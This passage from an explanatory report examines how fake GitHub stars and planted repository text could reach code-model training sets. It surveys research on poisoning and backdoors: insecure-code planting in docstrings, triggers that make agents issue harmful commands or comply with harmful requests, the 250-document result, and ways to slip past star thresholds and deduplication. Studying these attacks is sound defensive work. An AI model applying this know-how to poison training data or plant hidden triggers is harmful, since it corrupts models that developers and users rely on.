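| Stars on those repositories | 3.1 million | 3.81 million |
| Accounts in campaigns | 278,000 | 301,000 |
| Repositories with campaigns in July 2024 | 3,216 | 3,499 |

The new block overlapped with months StarScout had already searched, and it turned up more in those months too, as the last row shows. Both papers use a 30-day window, which the first describes as 15 days on either side of a midpoint.

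Before 2022, most months had ten or fewer repositories with suspected fake star campaigns. The number rose to thousands in 2024. At the peak in July 2024, repositories with these campaigns made up 16.66% of all repositories that gained at least 50 stars that month.

Fake stars are a small share of all stars. He and colleagues put them at 1% or less in every month, but their totals of 3.81 million out of 326 million come to 1.2%, so some months must have been higher. A few fake stars can still make a repository stand out because most repositories have so few. An order of 50 is tiny compared with VS Code's total, but it puts an unknown project among the roughly 21,000 that gained that many in a month.

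### What the stars promoted

About 90% of the repositories with campaigns had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025. GH Archive records events but no files, so He and colleagues had to judge most of these repositories by their names. The names often suggested pirated software, cryptocurrency bots or game cheats. "Bot" appeared 1,071 times, "free" 856 times and "crack" 721 times.

They infer that most were phishing repositories, which trick visitors into running malware. The evidence is indirect, but repositories with similar names that were still online often contained malware. In one example, the README described a blockchain application, but the code stole the user's cryptocurrency. StarScout flagged 109 of the repository's 111 stars as suspected fakes. Of the repositories with campaigns, 84% were active for less than ten days.

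The other 1,783 repositories were still online, and He and colleagues read READMEs from three groups of them. One group had appeared on GitHub Trending, a page of fast-rising projects, another was linked to published software packages, and the third was a random sample of 299 from the rest. In that sample, 31% were spam or phishing, 20% tutorials or demonstrations, 15% AI projects, 13% tools and applications, and 10% blockchain projects. Across all three groups, AI came second and blockchain third. Many of the AI repositories belonged to startups or accompanied academic papers.

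These surviving projects matter more for training data than the short-lived traps do. They have real documentation and stay online long enough for a crawler to find them.

Few repositories with fake star campaigns reached a wide audience. Only 78 of the 18,617 appeared in an archive of GitHub Trending, although that archive covers just five programming languages. Another 229 were linked to published packages, and 70% of those packages had no other packages depending on them.

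### Do bought stars attract real ones?

Buyers may hope that a high count attracts real users. He and colleagues tested this by predicting each repository's real stars in one month from its real and fake stars in earlier months. Their preferred model is

log(real, this month) = 0.364 · log(real, last month) + 0.148 · log(real, two months ago) + 0.097 · log(all earlier real) + 0.074 · log(fake, last month) + 0.029 · log(fake, two months ago) − 0.045 · log(all earlier fake) + a term for the repository + a term for the month.

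The last two terms control for lasting differences between repositories, such as one having a better idea, and for changes that affect all of GitHub in a given month.

Because the model uses logarithms, each number relates one percentage change to another. If a repository doubles its fake stars in one month, the model predicts about 5% more real stars in the next month and 2% more in the month after. Doubling its real stars predicts 29% more in the next month. The effect of fake stars turns negative from the third month, when doubling the total number of fake stars gained three or more months earlier predicts about 3% fewer real stars.

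The short-term effect is small but appears in every version of the model that He and colleagues tried, with look-back periods of one to six months. The long-term effect is harder to interpret because, as they acknowledge, an inexperienced maintainer might both buy stars and run a project that people lose interest in, in which case the stars wouldn't be the cause.

GH Archive doesn't record when stars are removed, as ClickHouse's *Everything You Always Wanted To Know About GitHub* explains, so the model still counts fake stars that GitHub has since removed. This could explain why the benefit of fake stars fades, but not why it becomes a disadvantage.

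### False positives and missed cases

To check how well StarScout finds campaigns, He and colleagues tested it against a known malware operation, the Stargazers Ghost Network. StarScout detected 688 of the network's 847 repositories (81%) and 11,903 of its 15,672 accounts (76%).

Checking how many detections are correct is harder, because a bought star looks like any other. Hao He and colleagues chose not to buy stars for a test, since that would fund the sellers. Instead, they checked which flagged repositories and accounts had disappeared from GitHub, and compared them with random repositories that had at least 50 stars and random accounts that had starred those repositories.

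| Share no longer on GitHub | Before clean-up | After clean-up | Random comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 70% | 90% | 5% |
| Repositories flagged for near-inactive accounts | 14% | 79% | 5% |
| Accounts | 19% | 57% | 4% |

The second row shows how much the clean-up matters. Before it, the search for near-inactive accounts mostly found repositories that stayed online, many of them presumably legitimate.

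This is good evidence that StarScout finds malicious campaigns. It is weaker evidence about a startup or research group with a suspicious jump in stars, because GitHub is much less likely to delete their repositories, whether or not they bought stars. The test of missed cases has the same bias because it also used a malware operation.

If 60 students each opened an account to star their lecturer's new project and never used GitHub again, StarScout would wrongly report a campaign. He and colleagues note that even with 99% accuracy, about 180 repositories would be listed wrongly. They therefore avoid naming projects that aren't obviously malicious, and consider the evidence too weak to punish anyone. GitHub could check the evidence against information outsiders don't have, such as IP addresses.

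StarScout also can't count small purchases, because it excludes repositories with fewer than 50 suspected fake stars. One seller's advertising suggests that StarScout misses many fake stars. According to Saxena, the seller claims to have delivered 3.1 million stars, nearly as many as StarScout attributes to all campaigns in five and a half years. The seller may be exaggerating.

### GitHub's rules and US law

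GitHub's policies ban fake accounts, automated starring and activity in return for rewards, as He and colleagues explain in the first version of their paper. GitHub also removes fake stars, but not consistently. In one phishing repository, nearly all of the 149 fake stars were gone, but the malware was still online. Another repository looked like a machine learning project at first and gained a malware link six months later. It still had 175 of its 197 fake stars after a year.

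Buying or selling fake stars may also be illegal in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, published a rule on fake reviews in the Federal Register (2024). One section, *Misuse of fake indicators of social media influence* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), bans buying or selling such indicators when the buyer or seller knew or should have known that the indicators were fake. The ban applies to buyers only if the indicators also materially misrepresent their influence or importance for a commercial purpose. For sellers, it is enough that customers could use the indicators that way.

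The FTC had already reached a settlement with Devumi, a company accused of selling fake indicators of influence. *Website and Its Operator Settle FTC Charges* (Smith and Gordon, 2019) describes the settlement as the first of its type. Under the new rule, penalties can reach $53,088 per violation (Everything-PR, *FTC Fake Review Rule*, 2026). According to FTC guidance, advertising agencies and brokers can also be liable. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) reminds companies of the ban.

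Whether the rule covers GitHub is less certain. JD Supra's *What the FTC's Final Rule Means for Fake Indicators* gives examples such as followers, likes, saves and shares, but not stars. The definition covers any metric the public uses to assess a person or organisation, and a star is similar to a like or a save. But a court would still have to accept that GitHub counts as social media.

If it does, a startup that buys stars to attract investors would be a clear case. A company that buys them so that models learn to recommend its product would also have a commercial purpose, but the student who wants future AI assistants to admit their mistakes probably wouldn't.

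### Developments in 2026

Campaigns have continued. *Fake GitHub Stars and AI Videos Mask a Crypto Clipper* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in June on cryptocurrency-stealing malware that hid behind fake stars and AI-narrated YouTube videos. InsiderLLM's *Fake 'Local AI' Repos on GitHub Trending* describes nine new accounts that posted fake installers for AI tools within two hours in November. The repositories contained only READMEs that sent visitors to a harmful download elsewhere.

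In December, Antipov (2026) reported in *Новый вредоносный репозиторий каждые 30 секунд* (A new malicious repository every 30 seconds) that large numbers of malicious repositories on GitHub and Hugging Face were targeting gamers, with hundreds of thousands of stars as part of the deception. One repository every 30 seconds is 2,880 a day, which would be less than 1% of GitHub's new repositories at the late-2025 rate, even if all of them were on GitHub.

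Fake popularity may also affect what chatbots recommend. *Manufactured credibility meets AI-assisted discovery (Island)* (Neely, 2026) summarises an investigation by the security firm Island into 88 repositories with faked stars, forks and commit histories. When Island's researchers asked ChatGPT for the best options for a certain kind of software, one of the 88 was among its top suggestions. Island couldn't tell which signal had caused the recommendation. ChatGPT may have found the repository through search, so the case isn't evidence that fake stars affected its training.

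Outsiders have lost much of the data they need to detect fake stars. In *Upcoming access restrictions to public API endpoints and UI views* (2026), GitHub announced on 30 June that only a repository's administrators and collaborators would be able to see who had starred it. GitHub said it was making the change because spammers were using the lists to collect user data.

The replacement, described in GitHub's *New API endpoint provides privacy-safe star history data* (2026), gives star counts over time without names. Tianzhou's *The New GitHub Star History API* shows that it includes a number for each day. An outsider can still see that a quiet project gained a hundred stars in one day, but can't see whether those accounts had ever done anything else or had also starred the same ten other projects, and StarScout needs those details about the accounts.

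StarScout got its data on who starred what from GH Archive, which is now a poor source. According to ClickHouse, GH Archive's feed has contained almost nothing but code uploads since mid-2025. Another archive, gitwal, still records stars but covers only 43% of the hours since 2013. If its gaps are spread evenly, a batch of 50 fake stars would show up as about 21, fewer than the 25 StarScout needs. Repeating the study for 2026 would be difficult without GitHub's help.

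### What bought stars would change in a training set

The promotional effect of fake stars is short-lived, but this doesn't matter to someone who wants to get a text into training data. They don't need readers, only a high star count on the day an AI developer records it. How much the stars help depends on the developer's rule for selecting repositories.

Buying stars makes little difference when the threshold is five, because five classmates could provide them for free. The threshold mainly excludes people who don't try to pass it, and presumably nearly all of them are honest.

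Few people have a hundred friends on GitHub, so buying stars makes more of a difference with a threshold of 100, such as the one for The Pile. Figures in the first version of the StarScout paper show how many repositories with campaigns would have passed:

| Stars per repository | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted repositories, all stars received | 88 | 139 | 247 |
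| Surviving repositories, all stars received | 102 | 171 | 286 |
| Surviving repositories, count in October 2024 | 18 | 96 | 284 |

More than half of the deleted repositories had received over 100 stars, as had about three quarters of the surviving ones. By October 2024, the typical survivor had 96 stars, because GitHub had removed some and users had perhaps withdrawn others. About half of the survivors would therefore have been kept out of a dataset with a threshold of 100 stars, but at least three quarters would still have met a threshold of five.

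This protection works only if developers use the count that GitHub currently displays. If they add up star events from GH Archive instead, they still count every star GitHub has removed. For recent repositories, this method undercounts stars, because the log now misses most of them, real or fake.

A high star threshold can even increase the share of repositories with fake stars, because it removes few of them but nearly all the others. In a random sample of 10,000 repositories with at least 50 stars, He and colleagues found that StarScout had flagged 3.9%. If nine in ten of those later disappeared, as most repositories with campaigns did, the rest would make up about 0.4%, or one in 250, of the repositories with at least 50 stars in a later crawl. By contrast, if all 1,783 surviving repositories with campaigns were in The Stack v3, they would be about one in 97,000 of its 173 million repositories.

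Requirements beyond star counts help filter out repositories with fake stars. Seed-Coder's rule for commits also requires 100 days of maintenance, and most repositories with fake-star campaigns are active for fewer than ten days. Forks are a weaker safeguard because about 7% of the accounts in these campaigns mostly star and fork repositories, probably for sellers who offer both. Histories can also be faked, as they were in the 88 repositories that Island investigated.

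### Bought stars and the choice among copies

Buying a few stars can have the greatest effect when a dataset keeps only the most-starred of several similar files, because the buyer's copy only needs more stars than the original. About 74% of SantaCoder's data came from repositories with fewer than ten stars. If the same is true of READMEs, a copy with ten stars would be kept instead of the original about three quarters of the time.

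Altered copies of real projects are common on GitHub, although the known ones contain malware links rather than seeded claims. In *How I found 10,000 GitHub repositories distributing Trojan malware*, Orchid (2026) describes searching for one of their own projects and finding a stranger's copy of it. The copy had the same name, description and history, but its README had a new link to a zip archive. Orchid then wrote a script that found 10,000 repositories with the same pattern. GitHub took about six weeks to remove the two that Orchid first reported.

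GitHub did not classify any of the 10,000 as forks, so The Stack v3's five-star minimum for forks would not have applied to them. Adding a single link changes only a few runs of words, so the copy and the original would usually end up in the same group.

In the two repositories Orchid watched, someone replaced the latest commit every few hours. In version 2 of The Stack, that would nearly always have been enough for a copy to win the tie-break against the original if neither had any stars or forks. Version 3 would normally keep the original, which is older, but a single bought star on the copy would make it keep the copy instead.

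Stars don't affect how The Stack v3 treats a text that has no near-duplicates. They also don't affect ordinary files in Seed-Coder or files in Stack-Edu, which a quality scorer selects. Bought stars could help in these cases only indirectly, for example if real users notice the project and write about it elsewhere. StarCoder is an exception among datasets without a star threshold because it labels files by star range. A typical campaign would have moved an unknown project into the group with 100 to 1,000 stars.

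### The date of the crawl

Each version of a dataset keeps the star counts from the day its developers recorded them, so it still includes stars that GitHub later removes and excludes any bought later. Similarly, if a crawler copies a phishing repository on its only day online, the README can stay in the dataset for years after GitHub deletes the original.

That probably happens rarely, because most repositories with campaigns are active only briefly. For the first version of their paper, He and colleagues tried to recover the contents of deleted repositories from archives such as Software Heritage and World of Code, and succeeded for less than 1%. Version 2 of The Stack used files from Software Heritage, so it probably contains very few of these repositories. Its developers also stopped taking removal requests for StarCoder2 in November 2023, before the surge in fake stars.

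The crawl for version 3 ended in August 2025, after the surge. It could include campaigns from 2024 that were still online and newer ones that StarScout never scanned. Many phishing READMEs closely resemble each other, so near-duplicate removal would reduce a large campaign to a few files.

Hao He and colleagues measured fake stars on GitHub but didn't check how many of the repositories with fake stars are in a training set. Researchers could check this for an open dataset such as The Stack v3, which lists the repository of each file, by matching that list against the team's published detections. They could then count how often the copy of a file that the dataset kept came from a repository with a fake-star campaign. The count would be a minimum, because StarScout leaves out small purchases and everything after 2024.

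## Text and code planted in repositories: experiments and attempts

Getting a repository into a training set, with or without bought stars, only matters if the model learns from it. Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) tested this in *You Autocomplete Me* for code completion, the code editor feature that suggests how a line might continue. They added files with insecure code to the training data of two small models, and in most tests the models learned to suggest that code.

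### The first experiment

Schuster and colleagues chose their training data by stars, as was common at the time. They trained on 2,800 of the 3,400 top-starred Python repositories with suitable files in a 2020 archive of GitHub. They also noted that selecting by stars gave little protection, because about 600 stars were enough to put a Python repository in the top 5,000 and several websites already sold stars. At the prices He and colleagues found in 2024, 600 stars would have cost between $60 and $972.

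Schuster and colleagues put the planted files straight into the training data, so their experiment shows what can happen once the files are there, but not how likely they are to be collected. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) lists boosting a repository's visibility among the ways to get planted code collected, but warns that such methods take a lot of resources and that dataset creators may never pick up the repository.

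Schuster and colleagues tested three insecure choices. The first was ECB, an encryption mode that reveals patterns because it encrypts identical blocks of text identically. The second was an outdated version of SSL, a protocol for secure connections. The third was using too few rounds of scrambling to turn a password into an encryption key. For each choice, they inserted the insecure line into 800 genuine files, and they added more files to keep the models' other suggestions normal.

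One model was based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The other, Pythia, had an older design that Microsoft had used in its code editor. The table gives the share of test files in which the insecure choice was the model's top suggestion, without and with the planted files.

| Insecure choice | GPT-2 model | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| ECB encryption | 0% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Outdated SSL | 2.2% → 90.5% | 0% → 39.5% |
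| Too few rounds | 0.6% → 77.4% | Not tested |

The GPT-2 model's top five suggestions included the right completion about 93% of the time with or without the planted files, so a developer who ran only the usual tests of general accuracy would have noticed nothing wrong.

Schuster and colleagues also tried to change the suggestions for only one project, but the change affected other files too. In the GPT-2 model, ECB became the top suggestion in 49.5% of the targeted project's files and in 22% of other files.

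A modern dataset would probably have excluded most of these files. They were copies of files from top-starred repositories with a few lines inserted, so near-duplicate removal like The Stack's would usually have dropped them and kept the popular originals.

### Code hidden in docstrings

In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) used less planted data and a more capable model. They further trained CodeGen, a pretrained code model with 350 million parameters, on 80,000 Python files, 160 of which (0.2%) were planted. They tested four security weaknesses and counted an attack as successful if at least one of ten suggestions contained the intended insecure code.

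When Aghakhani and colleagues planted insecure code in the files as ordinary code, the attack succeeded for 41.9% of the test prompts. When they moved the whole file into a docstring, which Python never runs, it still succeeded for 41.3%. Security scanners usually skip docstrings, so a developer who checks only the working code in a dataset can miss planted material. A third version, in which the planted files left out part of the insecure code and the model had to fill it in, succeeded for 20.4%.

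The docstrings that Aghakhani and colleagues planted contained code, and the model only had to repeat outside a docstring what it had seen inside one. They didn't test an English sentence recommending the insecure function, so their result doesn't show that planted prose can change the code a model writes.

They also doubled the genuine data without adding planted files, which halved the planted share. The success rates fell only slightly, to 36.3% for ordinary code and 34.8% for docstrings.

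Longer training weakened the attack, which surprised the researchers. For one of the weaknesses, the docstring version succeeded for 77.5% of prompts after two epochs and 50% after ten. If this holds more widely, the four or five passes over the data in StarCoder2's training wouldn't necessarily help someone who plants text.

The insecure code for the hardest weakness to plant appeared only seven times in the 18,310 repositories that Aghakhani and colleagues had collected. The code for the two easiest appeared 504 and 87 times. The researchers suspect that a model is harder to push towards something it has rarely seen. This is a guess based on only four weaknesses, but if it is right, an unusual claim would be harder to plant than a common mistake.

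The 160 files were also 16 copies or variants of each of 10 originals. Removing near-duplicates could have cut them to a handful, although Aghakhani and colleagues doubt that this would stop a determined attacker.

### Are larger models harder to influence?

Aghakhani and colleagues repeated the test on a CodeGen model with 2.7 billion parameters. It was slightly less affected, at 35.4% for ordinary code and 34.6% for docstrings. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a strong effect in the opposite direction.

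Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. They had planted 0.1% of that text, in documents that linked a certain kind of file path to a harmful command. They then trained the models further, using only clean data, to act as command-line agents. Each agent had 32 attempts at every test request, and they counted a request as a success if the agent issued the harmful command at least once. The success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. Models trained without the planted documents never issued the command.

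The two results are less contradictory than they look. CodeGen had no further training after it learned from the planted files, whereas Hu and colleagues' models went through three more stages of training on clean data. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at keeping a rare association through those stages, an advantage the CodeGen experiment couldn't have shown. All of these models are far smaller than current commercial ones, so neither trend is strong evidence about how those would behave.

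The form of the planted text mattered even more than the size of the model. Some documents imitated conversations in which an assistant issued the command. Others stated the rule in prose written like changelogs, manual pages, forum answers or commit messages. With the largest model, the prose documents succeeded for 92.7% of requests and the imitated conversations for 3.2%.

This is the best evidence so far that the kind of prose found in repositories can change what a model does. But Hu and colleagues inserted the prose at random positions in a collection of web pages, so it did not pass through GitHub or any of the filters for GitHub data. They also planted a fixed command, and say it is an open question whether less rigid behaviour would last as well. The student's sentence about admitting mistakes describes behaviour of this less rigid kind, because the habit would look different in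 every conversation.

Another obstacle is the amount of text needed, since 0.1% of StarCoder2's mix of 913 billion tokens would be about a million Markdown files of average length. Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller shares with a different trigger, a string that almost never occurs in normal text. At 0.1%, the model issued the command for 20% of requests. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the rate was 1.4%. That is a small effect from a single training run, but one person could produce 2,500 documents.

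In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) trained an even larger code model, with 32 billion parameters, to write insecure code when the programmer's code had a certain formatting style. It did so in up to 95% of cases. However, the attacker in their scenario trains the model and then publishes it as a helpful free download. Someone who can only upload files to GitHub doesn't control the training, so the 95% figure is weak evidence about the effect of planted repositories.

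Most of the experiments on code models also fine-tune a pretrained model on a small dataset, which may exaggerate the danger to pretraining. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study in which pretrained models were more susceptible to poisoning than models trained from scratch.

### Finding the planted files

Developers could try to detect planted files before training. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested three ways of doing this on about 1,200 Python examples, where some secure solutions had been replaced with insecure ones that did the same job.

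Two of the methods look for examples that a trained model represents internally in an unusual way. Neither worked reliably, even when a fifth of the data was planted. Schuster and colleagues had already got poor results with the same two methods, even though they gave the defender some of the attacker's files to learn from.

The best method was static analysis, in which a program searches code for known security mistakes without running it. It found 35 of the 60 planted examples but also flagged 80 harmless ones.

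Such false alarms become a bigger problem when planted files are rare. In the set with no planted examples, the scanner flagged 91 of 1,200, or 7.6%. If it did equally well on a million files, 1,000 of them planted, it would find about 580 of the planted files and raise some 76,000 false alarms. A developer might accept discarding the wrongly flagged files, given that ByteDance dropped about a tenth of its GitHub data for low quality, but more than 400 planted files would remain.

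Other detectors look for code that reads oddly. According to *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (2025), the earlier detector CodeDetector can find planted code that relies on a single unusual word but not code that relies on several. The paper proposes measuring how natural each piece of code is, since planted fragments tend to make it less predictable. A false sentence in a README may be natural English, and it contains no security mistake for a scanner to find.

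Developers can also repair a model after training. Schuster and colleagues removed the least active units from part of the GPT-2 model and trained it again on clean data. ECB went from the top suggestion in every test file to the top suggestion in none, but accuracy fell by about two percentage points. Aghakhani and colleagues removed far fewer units from CodeGen, and the attack still succeeded for more than half of the prompts. Both repairs require data that the developer knows is clean, which is hard to guarantee if that data also comes from GitHub.

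### CoProtector: planting as protection

Some people want to plant data to defend their own work. In 2021, GitHub released Copilot, a coding assistant trained on public repositories regardless of their licences, and many programmers objected. In *CoProtector*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2021) responded with a tool for making repositories harmful to train on. The researchers, from Monash University in Australia, ShanghaiTech University in China and the University of Technology Sydney, published the tool's code on GitHub.

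CoProtector adds files of spoiled code to a developer's own repository. It can replace the names in a program with random words, or reverse the meaning of a comment, so that "save json file" becomes "delete json file". It can also add a watermark, a set of odd words that a model will learn to associate with each other. If the word "watermelon" in a request makes a model produce the other words in the set, this suggests the model was trained on the repository.

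The tool adds a notice file to the repository and a warning at the top of the README so that crawlers can avoid the repository. Sun and colleagues also allow for "bluff" repositories, which have the warning but no spoiled code. But the documented steps for The Stack don't include a check for such a notice, so an author who relied on it would also have to use the opt-out.

Sun and colleagues tested the tool on three small models, using 394,471 pairs of Java functions and comments from GitHub. One of the models searches for code that matches a description. They scored it by the mean reciprocal rank,

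MRR = (1/N) · Σ 1/rank,

where N is the number of searches and rank is the position of the right answer in the results. When they added one spoiled example for every ten genuine ones, the score fell by between 1.1% and 7.3%, depending on how they had spoiled the code.

That is a modest loss for so much spoiled code. One spoiled file for every ten files in StarCoder2's repository data would be more than 50 million spoiled files.

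The watermark is more promising, because it worked when only one example in a thousand carried it. Sun and colleagues asked the models the same questions with and without the trigger word, then used a statistical test to compare how often the watermark appeared. They needed at most 500 questions to detect it. But each developer chooses their own watermark, so one developer would have to supply all of the watermarked examples, which numbered about 400 in the experiment. If the number of examples matters more than their share, as Aghakhani and colleagues' results suggest, a few hundred might also be enough in a much larger dataset. Sun and colleagues didn't test this, and they didn't show that the watermark works on models they hadn't trained themselves.

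### Poison Fountain: planting as protest

Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, is an attempt to damage AI models by feeding bad data to the crawlers that collect text for training. Its organisers are anonymous. Futurism reports that they work for major US AI companies, but this comes from a single source who spoke to the news site The Register.

Poison Fountain supplies code with deliberate bugs, and website owners who support the project link to this code from their pages. GitHub plays only a minor part, hosting a related program called Miasma. A website owner can install Miasma to send crawlers Poison Fountain's material, along with endless links back to more of it. The buggy code itself is on ordinary websites, so a developer who copies Miasma's repository gets the program and its README but none of that code.

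Nobody has shown that Poison Fountain has affected a trained model. Its organisers could do so by publishing results from a small model trained with and without their data, as Sun and colleagues did, but that wouldn't show how much of the material gets past a large developer's filters.

### Has a released model learned planted text?

Released models do learn from repositories. Sun and colleagues note that Copilot sometimes reproduced copyleft code from its training data exactly. The original Copilot worked from the code in the programmer's editor and didn't search the web, so it must have learned that code in training. But the programmers who wrote the code had published it as normal software and weren't trying to influence a model.

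Insecure suggestions from a released model are much weaker evidence of planting, because programmers often make these mistakes and a model can learn them without any attacker. A study that Sun and colleagues cite found that about 40% of Copilot's suggestions were insecure, mainly because nobody had vetted the training data. Before Aghakhani and colleagues planted anything, CodeGen already gave the insecure answer they were looking for on 12.5% of the prompts for one of the weaknesses.

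The best-known cases of planted prose don't involve GitHub, and they seem to have reached chatbots through search. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who used a personal website to publish a false article about which tech journalists are best at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours, which suggests search rather than training, although the title refers to training data.

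AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers whose members spread false stories for AI systems to pick up. They once got the AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. AI search summaries draw on pages the search engine has just found, so this case doesn't show that a model learned the story in training. ChatGPT may also have found the faked repository it recommended to Island's researchers through a search.

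Companies have a motive to plant marketing in training data. Aghakhani and colleagues give the example of a cloud provider that wants coding assistants to suggest its own libraries over a rival's. A security scanner would not flag such code. The planting would also be hard to prove, since a model may recommend a product just because many people have written about it.

Collections of system prompts are a more promising place to look. A system prompt is the set of instructions a company gives its chatbot before a conversation starts. Some GitHub repositories that collect them have many stars, so a star threshold wouldn't exclude them. If a model can recite another company's system prompt with search switched off, it probably learned the prompt in training, though possibly from a news article or forum post. If the model also repeats a mistake found only in the repository's copy, that would be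 much better evidence that it learned from the repository.

Few real cases are documented, and none of the cases above shows that a released model learned planted prose from a repository. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since the big commercial developers don't publish their training data and anyone who had succeeded would have good reason to keep quiet.

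## How many documents it takes, and whether they can carry a claim

Hu and colleagues set the amount of planted text as a share of the training data, as most earlier experiments did. If the effect depends on that share, larger datasets are safer, because an author has to publish more text to reach it. In October 2025, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the Alan Turing Institute challenged this. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 planted documents changed the behaviour of every model tested, even though the largest was more than 20 times the size of the smallest.

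### The 250-document study

Souly and colleagues wanted the models to write gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain rare string of characters, the trigger, and to write normally otherwise. Each planted document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text from The Pile, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

They trained models of four sizes from scratch, each on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the data. To separate the effect of model size from that of data volume, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of data. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times with different random settings, for 72 models.

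| Parameters | Training tokens (billions) | Share taken up by 250 planted documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 | 0.00016% |

To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 excerpts of ordinary text, once with the trigger added and once without it as a control. They compared the two continuations by perplexity, a measure that is high for gibberish. If the trigger raised perplexity by 50, the text was visibly damaged. With 250 or 500 planted documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while the continuations without the trigger stayed normal. A hundred documents were not enough at any size.

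The graphs in Anthropic's own account of the study show that models usually learned the behaviour after processing between 100 and 250 planted documents, however much ordinary text they had also processed.

Souly and colleagues got a similar result with a second behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters that is unrelated to the Pythia Schuster and colleagues used. They varied the planted share from 0.1% to 5%, and the success rate again followed the number of planted examples.

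They also fine-tuned a finished chat model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The curve they fitted to the results is

success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the size of the fine-tuning dataset and β the number of planted examples. For a success rate of 80%, it gives about 30 planted examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. A hundred times as much data therefore calls for only four more planted examples. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so the exact numbers mean little, but the weak dependence on n is clear.

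### What a fixed number changes

Suppose someone wanted to produce the gibberish effect in a model trained on StarCoder2's mix of 913 billion tokens. If the poisoned share of the training data mattered, they would need about 1,500 READMEs of 1,000 tokens each to match the share in the 13-billion-parameter model's data, and about five times as many for the 4.9 trillion tokens of The Stack v3. If the number of poisoned documents matters instead, 250 would be enough for either dataset. In the StarCoder2 mix, 250 such READMEs would be 0.00003% of the tokens.

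Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which would make up for the dilution. They didn't test models above 13 billion parameters or datasets above 260 billion tokens, so applying the result to StarCoder2's mix, let alone to a commercial model, is an extrapolation.

Later work suggests that dilution can still matter when the number of planted examples is near the minimum needed. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on examples meant to make them answer Michael in German. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B learned this from 500 planted examples but not from 400. With 500 planted examples, adding more clean data lowered the success rate, but with 1,500, the highest rate in each run stayed between 42% and 62%, even with 400,000 clean examples. In some settings, the models learned the behaviour only when the training data also included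 clean examples.

Writing 250 documents is easy, but getting them into the training data is usually harder. Anthropic points out that anyone who could guarantee a place for one web page could make that page longer. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment planted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of surviving the crawl and the filters. At that rate, getting 250 into a dataset would take about 190,000 comments.

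There seems to be no such estimate for GitHub. StarCoder2's developers kept nearly all their Markdown after removing near-duplicates, so a README probably had a much better chance of being included than a web comment has. Stack-Edu's developers dropped most of their Markdown, and a scorer like the one they used would presumably reject a page of random tokens.

### Why gibberish is easier to teach than a claim

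The trigger appears nowhere else in the training data, so the model learns only to follow it with gibberish. When a claim is about a familiar subject, the training data also includes other documents on that subject, which may teach the model something different.

A crude model of this treats the competing documents as votes:

support = s / (s + c),

where s is the number of documents that make the claim and c the number that contradict it. For the trigger, c is zero and the support is 100%, whatever the size of the dataset. For a claim with 250 documents behind it and 10,000 against it, the support is 2.4%. If the dataset doubles and the contrary documents double with it, the support falls to 1.2%. So for a contested claim the share matters again, but it is the share of text on that subject and not of the whole dataset.

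This is an inference, not a result from the 250-document study, and real models don't simply tally the documents for each claim. But it fits earlier research, cited in *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), suggesting that models trained on conflicting claims often favour the more frequent one.

Gibberish is also easy to teach a model because any nonsense counts as success. A model that has learned a claim has to express one particular idea in answer to new questions. Even with a rare trigger, a more specific behaviour can take far more text. In Hu and colleagues' experiment with a harmful command, 2,500 documents had very little effect.

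### False beliefs that survived chat training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted claims without a trigger in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), a year before the 250-document study. They trained models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, replacing 0.1% of the text, or 100 million tokens, with imitated conversations in which an assistant always favoured one side of a comparison. Fifty comparisons were between products, such as HP and Epson printers, and fifty were factual, with the wrong answer planted.

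Zhang and colleagues then turned the models into chatbots, first with example conversations and then with pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards they reworded the same comparisons and checked which of two prepared answers had the higher probability under each model. The planted answer had the higher probability more often in models trained on planted text than in models without it, for products as well as facts. One chatbot's output described Texas as slightly smaller than California and gave made-up areas for both.

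This is good evidence that a planted claim can survive later training. The measure is lenient, though, because a model can assign a higher probability to the wrong answer than to the alternative and still generate something else when its output isn't limited to those two options.

A second planted behaviour, complying with harmful requests after a trigger, did not measurably survive. This may be because safety training deals with harmful requests directly, while the example conversations presumably had little to do with Texas or printers, so the other effect remained. The 250-document study is consistent with this explanation. Souly and colleagues took a Pythia model with a planted habit of switching to German and trained it to answer German questions in English. The habit almost vanished after 2,000 examples, whereas ordinary further pretraining had weakened it only slowly.

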